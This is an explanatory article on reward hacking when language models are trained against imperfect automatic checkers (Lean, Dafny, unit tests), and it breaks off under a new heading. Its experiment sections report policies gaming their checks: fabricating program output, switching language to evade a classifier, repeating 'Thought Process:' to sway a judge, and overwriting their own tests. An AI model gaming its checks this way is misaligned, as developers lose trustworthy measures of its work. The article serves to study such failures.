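# Goodhart risks in rewards from imperfect automatic checkers

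## What does a reward from an automatic checker measure?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models using rewards set by a program that checks their work. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short script can compare the model's answer with the correct one. For a programming task that comes with tests, a computer can run the model's code against them. For a theorem written in a formal language, a machine can check a proposed proof step by step. Because nobody has to read the output, a single training run can compute the reward millions of times.

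The checker, or verifier, is the program that returns the verdict. The intended goal is what the designers want from an output, whether or not the checker tests it. The reward given in training is only a proxy for that goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to Goodhart's work of 1975. Its examples include universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective, and a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

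A formal proof checker is in some ways a much more reliable measure than a game score. Its reliability depends on exactly what it checks and how training uses the result.

### Policies, rewards and one step of training

The policy is the model being trained. For each task, it defines a probability distribution over outputs. Given a theorem, for example, it has some probability of writing one proof, some of writing another, and some of writing nonsense. Training shifts probability towards outputs that earn more reward.

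In the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and called the result RLVR. The objective is the verified reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

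The approach spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about its reasoning model. For reasoning tasks, the rewards came from rules that checked whether the final answer matched the reference answer or the program passed its test cases. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models in this part of the training because it had found that a policy could easily exploit them in large runs. The run behind the first version of the model took 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs, far too many for human raters to score.

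DeepSeek's training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the policy writes a group of outputs, 16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and the checker scores each one. GRPO then compares every output with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "how much better a specific action is than the average". PPO, an earlier algorithm, estimates the expected reward with an extra network that is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

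Suppose three of eight attempts at one theorem pass the checker and get a reward of 1, while the other five fail and get 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing proof therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, roughly +1.29, and each failing one gets about −0.77. The update makes every token of the passing proofs somewhat more likely and every token of the failing ones somewhat less likely, with a cap on how much a single step can change these probabilities.

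A passing attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group pass. In a group of eight, the advantage is +2.65 if only one attempt passes and +0.38 for each passing attempt if seven do. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the proofs are correct. If one of the three passing proofs is worthless, it still gets the same +1.29 as the other two. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

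### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program for writing formal proofs and checking them by machine. Suppose a designer wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Someone first has to write the claim as a formal statement (usually called a specification when it is about a program), such as "for every natural number n there is a prime p greater than n." Lean treats this statement as a goal. The author of the proof, human or model, then writes tactics, which are commands that each close a goal or break it into simpler ones. One tactic might supply the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 as p, which leaves the goals of showing that this number is prime and that it is greater than n. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

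In a stage called elaboration, Lean runs the tactics in the author's text and translates the result into its core language, a much simpler formal logic. The kernel, a small program that implements the rules of that logic, then checks every step of the translated proof. So a bug in a tactic doesn't endanger the result. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), an account of a verification project in Lean, explains, the kernel will reject any invalid proof that the automation produces. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel, in Rust and in Lean itself, to cross-check the original. Bugs that let a false theorem through are rare, but they have occurred.

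The kernel's verdict is thus very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but human readers have to judge whether the theorem statement means what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to distinguish "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), in which more than fifty people used Lean to work out which algebraic laws imply which others, states that a verified proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless and that only human review guards against such flaws.

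In verified programming, an automatic checker often tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The Dafny reference manual describes a programming language with specifications built in. For a sorting routine, for example, the programmer writes that the output must be in order and contain the same elements as the input. Dafny translates the program and its specification into verification conditions, which are formulas that must all hold if the program meets the specification. It passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, typically Z3, which searches for values that would make a condition false. If the solver can show that no such values exist, the condition holds.

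In Lean, the policy supplies the proof and a small kernel checks it, whereas in Dafny the policy supplies a program, perhaps with hints, and the solver has to find the proof. A rejection by Dafny may therefore mean that the program is wrong, or only that the solver did not find a proof. The Dafny guide warns that irrelevant facts can lead the solver into fruitless reasoning, and that small edits can then change the outcome between success, failure and timeout. Dafny users also have to trust more software, since the translator and the solver are both large.

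Both kinds of checker need a time limit, however fast the hardware is. Certora, a company that makes a solver-based verifier, gives the theoretical reason for solvers in its documentation. Every known method takes exponential time on some classes of formula, and multiplication of unknown integers makes the problem undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. In Lean, a tactic can start a very long search, and a determined author can construct input on which even the kernel's check never ends. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* notes that an endless check looks just like a slow one from outside.

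Researchers choose a time limit for checking each proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, stop each check after 15 seconds. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) includes training runs with limits of 60 and 13 seconds. A check that reaches its limit times out without determining whether the proof is correct.

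### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an output that the checker accepts even though it fails the intended goal. A false negative is an output that meets the goal but that the checker does not accept, such as a correct proof that times out. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, 400 of them correct, and the checker rejects 20% of the correct ones and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. This gives 80 false negatives and 30 false positives.

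| | Checker accepts | Checker does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt meets the goal | 320 | 80 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Attempt fails the goal | 30 (false positives) | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The checker pays 350 rewards, and 30 of them, about one in twelve, go to errors.

The false-positive rate is a share of the wrong attempts (30 of 600), and the false-negative rate is a share of the correct ones (80 of 400). The share of rewards that go to wrong answers depends on both rates and on how often the policy is right. If the same checker grades harder problems, where only 40 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it rewards 32 correct attempts and 48 wrong ones. The error rates are unchanged, but 60% of the rewards now go to wrong answers.

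Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive if the designers care about valid reasoning and not just the final answer.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned the worry behind Goodhart's law into a definition. Each policy has a return, the total reward it can expect to collect, and one can compute that return under the true reward or under the proxy. The pair is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

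J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Rewarding the robot for the bedroom as well makes the proxy safe. Cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing, but any change that raises the reward now leaves at least as many rooms clean as before.

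In the table of 1,000 attempts, a rise in reward can mean more correct attempts or fewer. If the checker continues to pass 5% of wrong attempts and reject 20% of correct ones, each wrong attempt that becomes correct adds 0.75 of a reward on average, so no policy can get more reward by getting worse. But suppose the policy changes so that only 300 attempts are correct, and its wrong attempts are more often of a kind the checker misses, so that 20% of them pass. It then gets 240 rewards for correct attempts and 140 for wrong ones. Rewards have risen from 350 to 380 while correct attempts have fallen from 400 to 300, as in the definition. A false positive that the policy can learn to produce at will, as here, is an exploitable error.

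Ruling out reward hacking completely is nearly impossible. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy may be any probability distribution over actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Other unhackable pairs always exist when there is a finite list of policies, but a language model's probabilities can vary continuously.

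This theorem shows that a harmful change exists somewhere among the possible policies, but not whether training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative for this reason. What training does in practice depends on the kind of error and has to be determined by experiment.

### From intention to reward

The harness, the software around the checker, runs the checker, reads its output and turns the kernel's verdict into a reward. The reward can diverge from the goal at four points between the designer's wish for a proof that there are infinitely many primes and the number that enters the GRPO formula.

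Errors can enter when the designer turns an intention into a formal statement. If the designer means "for every n there is a prime greater than n" and writes "for some n" by mistake, the statement is still true but can be proved with just n = 0 and p = 2. The kernel correctly accepts that proof. In ordinary mathematics problems, the answer key serves as the formal statement, and a wrong key has the same kind of effect.

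The next step is from the statement to a verdict within the time limit. Suppose the statement is right and the policy writes a correct proof, but one of the proof's tactics searches for 20 seconds. If the limit is 15 seconds, Lean is stopped before it reaches a verdict.

Lean runs as a separate program, so the harness needs a script to interpret its output. If the script records a success whenever it finds no error messages, it will also record one when Lean crashes before printing anything. Such scripts usually aren't formally verified. *The Equational Theories Project* acknowledges that the scripts it used to run Lean and Lean's external checkers were not.

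The last step turns the verdict into a number. A check can end in acceptance, rejection or no decision, but the usual reward has only two values. Kim and Yun score a whole proof 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, so the correct proof that ran out of time gets the same 0 as gibberish. If three of the other seven attempts in its group pass, its advantage is −0.77; had the check finished, it would have been +1.00. Their method also scores individual tactics, so in a failed proof the steps before the first error get a different value from those after it. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a second reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. A policy can earn this second reward without getting any mathematics right.

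## When does training against an imperfect checker help, and when does it backfire?

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. A checker's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct. For example, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong attempts, whatever they contain, makes random false positives. The policy can't learn to produce or avoid these errors, because no feature of a wrong attempt makes it more or less likely to be accepted.

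### How random errors weaken the signal

Let FPR be the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate. A correct attempt earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward. If a fraction c of a large group is correct, the mean is FPR + J × c, and the subtraction leaves these averages:

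correct attempt: J × (1 − c)

wrong attempt: −J × c

A perfect checker would leave 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply the whole signal by J.

The checker in the table of 1,000 attempts accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75. With 400 correct attempts, the reward for a correct attempt averages 0.45 above the overall mean, and the reward for a wrong one averages 0.30 below it. With a perfect checker, these gaps would be 0.60 and 0.40. J is still 0.75 on the harder problems, where only 40 attempts were correct and 60% of the rewards went to wrong ones. The reward for a correct attempt there averages 0.72 above the mean and the reward for a wrong one 0.03 below it, so training still favours correct work.

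GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is J/σ. The checker's errors also change σ. On the harder problems, they shrink the gap from 5.10 to 2.76, which is 54% of its error-free size rather than the 75% that J alone would give. The same checker therefore slows learning more where the policy is weaker.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the course of training. If p is the policy's probability of a wrong output and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

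dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, p falls and the policy improves. When J is zero, correct and wrong attempts earn the same reward on average, so training favors neither. When J is negative, wrong attempts earn more than correct ones, and the policy gets steadily worse. The right-hand side is also zero when p = 1, because the policy never writes a correct output that training could reinforce.

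In this idealised model, noise with a positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Noise does affect where training ends if there is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, usually called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the reference model, so a weaker signal means lower final accuracy however long the run.

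### What happened when researchers flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly corrupting unit-test verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. They then measured how many of 594 held-out problems it solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
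|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results rank in the same order as J, and a slightly negative J was enough to destroy nearly all the model's ability. Rad and colleagues note that failing models may write longer outputs, and their software gave zero to any output over the length limit, which may explain some of that loss. The experiment supports the predicted direction of learning, but the runs with positive J were still behind the clean run when training stopped, so it can't show that they would have caught up.

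At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, so a pass gets a larger advantage when passes are rare. At the start of training, the checker with only false positives accepts about 74% of attempts, while the one with only false negatives accepts about 4%.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems and, for some questions, flipped the reward for every answer, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2, yet the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and training failed.

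Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them still teaches good habits. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". They gave a reward of 0.025 each time one appeared, up to a total of 1. This helped at first, and accuracy peaked at 70.2%. It then declined as the policy began to revisit its own reasoning repeatedly, until its outputs hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

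MATH-500 is a doubtful test for Qwen2.5 models, so these results don't justify using noisy checkers in general. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the same Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why random rewards helped. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. On newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards gave the model steady gains.

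Other models and tasks tolerate fewer bad rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that robustness to bad rewards depends on how well a model already suits the task. Qwen2.5-7B was robust on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was not, and neither was robust on hard logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. That noise level gives J = 0.4, which should only have slowed the model's learning.

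The training set-up also affects how much random flips hurt. Gupta and Joshi describe work by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a fixed budget and a KL penalty and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips. Their runs lacked GRPO's usual cap on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye stayed within 2 points of the clean result when they flipped up to 15% of whole groups, but lost 3.0 to 4.7 points when they flipped 10% of individual outputs, which Lv and colleagues had expected to be nearly harmless.

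A wrong answer key is a different kind of fault because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Earlier work had suggested that training on entirely wrong answer keys reduces performance by only about 5%. But according to a post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) on a paper by Zhu and Kang, those keys included many correct answers. With the correct ones removed, the loss in test accuracy was over 9%.

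### Planted triggers

A systematic error depends on some property of the output, so a policy can respond to it by writing outputs with that property more or less often. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker and observed how they affected training.

Their task was arithmetic with decimals, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always calculate the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions.

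In some runs the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python". In others it accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one. To plant false negatives, the researchers made it reject correct answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas. For comparison they also ran training with random errors. This is how often each trained model was right on new questions:

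| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

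Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%. The runs with "Certainly" therefore improved and then plateaued, while those with "python" fell far below their starting accuracy. Even the plateau somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the original Qwen model already scores 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes it choose its likelier words more often.

The two words had different effects because the reward taught the policy a different way of answering with each. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote a short program, made up the program's output and gave that as its answer. For the sum above, it answered −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

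Near misses led to a plateau because, by about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote. Whole groups of answers then passed, which left the policy with nothing to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it allowed only answers that were too high or only answers that were too low. This stricter checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but training produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo. Errors in one direction apparently push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome of training.

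### Why some triggers take over and others don't

To find out what decides the result, Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's conditional advantage. They scored a sample of the untrained model's outputs with the perfect checker, computed each output's advantage in the usual way, and averaged over those that contained the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They did this for many three-word phrases and trained a separate model with each chosen phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

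| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in correct working, so the policy learned them along with the arithmetic and then plateaued. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt. It was common at the start of training and tended to appear with bad answers, and the trained policy repeated the prompt endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" also tended to appear with bad answers but was rarer. The policy learned to do the arithmetic without using that phrase and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker.

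Even "python" did little harm when the checker accepted the word only half the time. The policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly normal. At that rate, a worthless answer containing "python" earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the policy can earn by learning to add. When the checker accepted it 80% of the time, the damage was serious but not total, and the Qwen run began to collapse and then partly recovered. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw in its checker had no effect.

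The policy learned to avoid features that triggered false negatives. When the checker rejected answers with the formula marker, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned as usual. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-identification software misclassify its answers. Both still improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. A policy cannot adapt this way if the checker rejects everything from one domain, because no output there ever earns a reward.

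Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional access to the perfect checker would help. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed, though more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger, but combined it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so all further progress came from the steps with the perfect checker.

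The broad pattern held with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the researchers tested only a single arithmetic task with simple errors that they chose. Policies also find flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the language model judging the answers was easily swayed by typical opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

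### The ideal optimum keeps errors at their initial share

A simple piece of theory says that accepted errors should never crowd out correct answers. Suppose training found the exact optimum of the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For one task, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where y runs over the possible outputs, r(y) is the reward, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one output to another can bring a gain. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

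π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted output has r = 1, so its probability grows by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, whether it is correct or not. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the ideal optimum as a filter: it removes rejected outputs and leaves the mixture of accepted ones as it was.

The harm from accepted errors depends on how often the reference model was already correct. For example, suppose it writes an accepted error 0.1% of the time on each of two tasks, but is correct 20% of the time on the easy task and only 0.01% of the time on the hard one. With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000.

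| | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 8.7% |
| Accepted errors | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 87.3% |
| Rejected | 79.9% | 0.02% | 99.89% | 4.0% |
| Errors as a share of accepted outputs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 91% | 91% |

On the hard task, the reward rises to 96%, but nearly all of it comes from wrong answers that the checker accepts. This is worrying for theorem proving, because when a prover almost never manages to prove a theorem, a rare loophole in the checker can account for most of the reward.

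The average over both tasks is misleading. Before training, errors make up 1% of accepted outputs, because nearly all accepted outputs come from the easy task. After training with a tiny β, almost every output is accepted, and errors make up 46% of accepted outputs. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that training had taught the policy to cheat, although the share of errors among accepted outputs had not changed on either task.

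Accuracy never falls in this calculation. As long as the checker accepts all correct work, the factor for accepted outputs can't be less than 1, so correct outputs become more common even on the hard task. An ideal filter therefore could not have lowered Qwen's accuracy from 20.6% to 0.6%.

### Why real training departs from the ideal

In practice, training takes many small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty. Even on a single task, these steps favour whichever accepted output is already more common. Li and colleagues show that if each output has its own adjustable parameters, the log of the ratio between two equally rewarded outputs changes in proportion to

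(π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V)

where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities and V is the share of all outputs that pass. If the hard task had just one correct output and one accepted error, the error would start ten times as likely and its lead would grow. On the easy task the correct output would pull ahead instead.

Language models don't have separate parameters for each output, so a step that makes one output likelier also changes the rest. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this sharing makes errors take up a growing share of accepted outputs. They sort outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the checker accepts all correct work. For each group, let s be the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise the log of that group's probability fastest. Let q be the share of errors among accepted outputs.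 Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, compares two directions. Moving along s_G − s_N favours correct outputs over rejected ones, and moving along s_H − s_G favours accepted errors over correct outputs. The term is positive if the directions broadly agree, because learning to be correct then helps the errors even more. Suppose a policy learns to write programs that handle the examples in a test suite. Leakage is positive if this raises its chance of memorising the examples more than its chance of solving the general problem. It is negative, and so helps suppress the errors, if learning to solve the problem makes memorising less likely.

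The second term, hack bias, comes from the rewards already going to errors. It is never negative, and it grows with q. For example, if leakage is −1 and the squared distance ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 4, the share of errors falls when q is below 25% and rises when q is above it. As that share rises, the hack bias grows, which favours a further rise. But the directions change during training, so the rise can stop or reverse.

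A growing share of errors does not by itself mean falling accuracy. If the policy passes more often overall, correct outputs can become more common too. With p now standing for the share of outputs that pass, accuracy falls when

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt

The left side is the loss in correct outputs from errors, and the right side is the gain from the higher pass rate. Suppose half of all outputs pass and 20% of the passing outputs are errors, so accuracy is 40%. If the pass rate rises to 52% but the share of errors among passing outputs rises to 25%, accuracy drops to 39%.

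In small simulated decision problems, Moya and colleagues found that reward and accuracy rose together when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start of training. When the initial share was 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and when it was 50%, accuracy fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the checker, and 40% failed it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

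### When many tasks share the same loophole

Parameter sharing also links different tasks. Li and colleagues studied this link in a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and gave a two-digit answer to each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others a group of problems, or all 64, shared one. The checker's false-positive rate was the same in every run.

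When each problem had its own loophole, training reduced errors from about 13% of accepted outputs to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one loophole, errors ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and accuracy averaged 84%. The difference was much larger with ordinary GRPO, where shared loopholes raised the share of errors by 66 percentage points and separate ones lowered it by 10.

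Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the policy more likely to give that answer everywhere. Each problem that rejects it has the opposite effect, because there the answer scores below the group's average. Li and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the other problems push a wrong answer up when

u_eff > V

Here V is the policy's overall pass rate, and u_eff is the weighted share of problems on which the checker accepts this wrong answer, out of all the problems where the policy might give it. Each problem is weighted by how likely the policy is to give the answer there and how strongly training on that problem carries over to others. Since V rises as the policy improves, training can amplify an error early and suppress it later.

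Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network to confirm that sharing was the cause. The number of problems with the same loophole then made almost no difference. A KL penalty moved the results back towards the ideal filter, as the theory predicts. This did not help when each problem had its own loophole, because ordinary training had been suppressing those errors. In that setting, a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%.

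### Does training inherit gaming or amplify it?

Researchers disagree about where reward hacking in trained models comes from. Some think the base model already made these errors and RLVR keeps them in roughly the same proportion. The theory of Rad and colleagues fits this view, as does Zhang's study of leaky unit tests, in which wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training. Others think RLVR amplifies a small initial tendency, which is consistent with the "python" runs and with work by Khalifa and colleagues on policies that learned to overwrite their own tests.

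The kind of error explains much of the conflict. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects, while those it can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. A policy can exploit an error only if it can produce the output that triggers it, and it turns to loopholes more readily when legitimate solutions seldom earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

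Li and colleagues offer a more specific hypothesis, under which training would tend to hold back exploitation of the flaws in Zhang's test suites, because those flaws differed from task to task. It would tend to amplify overwriting the tests, because that works on every task. In Lean, a flawed theorem statement would resemble Zhang's case, and a harness that records every crash as a success would resemble Khalifa's. The hypothesis only partly fits Zhang's result, because errors stayed level rather than declining. Nobody has yet measured u_eff for a full-sized language model.

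Developers may do better to choose which flaws to fix by how widely they are shared across problems. Li and colleagues tested this with a checker that had one loophole common to all problems and others that were separate. One repair closed the shared loophole and the other closed separate ones, and both left the same number of errors. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared loophole closed and 90.9% with the separate ones closed. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points, although the checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case.

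## What happens when the checker rejects correct work or runs out of time?

A longer time limit lets more correct proofs through, but no limit can let them all through, even in principle, however many computers a developer has.

### Why no limit is long enough for every statement

Suppose a computable function f gave a safe limit on proof length, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable. It would compute f(n) for the statement's length, generate every string of up to f(n) symbols, and run the proof checker on each one. The statement would be provable exactly when one of the strings passed, because every provable statement of that length would have a proof among them.

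Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide which statements are provable in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. The same is true of ordinary arithmetic and of the richer logic that Lean uses. So whatever computable rule sets the time limit, whether a flat 60 seconds or something more complex, some provable statement has a shortest proof that is too long for the checker to read in time.

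The length of the policy's proof is not a reliable guide to how long checking will take. Lean's tactics are programs in a general-purpose language, so a three-line proof can start a computation of any length, and no algorithm can always tell in advance whether it will end. Even in a decidable theory, deciding a statement can take too long to be practical. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm that decides statements about the addition of whole numbers needs, in the worst case, time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

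These results guarantee that exceptions exist, but not that they are common. They don't establish how many theorems in a training set need more than a minute, and most timeouts in practice have more ordinary causes.

### Why correct work times out in practice

Many Lean tactics search for a proof step by trying combinations of known facts, so one extra fact can multiply the number of combinations. Other tactics can loop forever, for example when a proof has Lean replace a with b and also b with a. A zero reward does no harm in that case, because the proof would never have finished. Solver-based verifiers are also sensitive to small edits, according to the Dafny guide.

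The solver can get stuck even on trivial claims. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, asked language models to propose loop invariants for 866 C programs. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop, and a verifier generally needs one to prove anything about a loop that can run any number of times. The verifier checked in parallel whether each proposed invariant was true and whether the program's final assertion followed from it. It refuted 56 of the invariants proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and at least one of the two checks timed out in 490 cases.

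A timeout can be a poor measure of difficulty. In one program, the model proposed the invariant c = y, and the verifier timed out. The invariant is true because both variables start at zero and each pass of the loop adds one to both. The loop runs at most five times, so a person could check every case by hand. The loop also adds the fifth power of y to a third variable, which may have slowed the verifier even though the invariant doesn't mention that variable.

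Wei and colleagues sorted 50 of the timeouts by hand and found a wrong invariant in only 7. Most of the other 43 invariants were true but not useful. In 19 cases the model had repeated the assertion the verifier was trying to prove, in 4 it had nearly done so, and in 9 the invariant was too weak to help. Only 5 were strong invariants that the verifier couldn't handle in time. In the remaining 6, the invariant was right but the program's own assertion was false. If the goal is a useful invariant and not merely a true one, far fewer than 43 of these timeouts count as false negatives.

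Raising the time limit helped, but nearly all of the gain came by 1,200 seconds. With GPT-5.2, the system solved 710 programs within 500 seconds, 761 within 1,200 and 763 within 1,800.

### Seconds or steps

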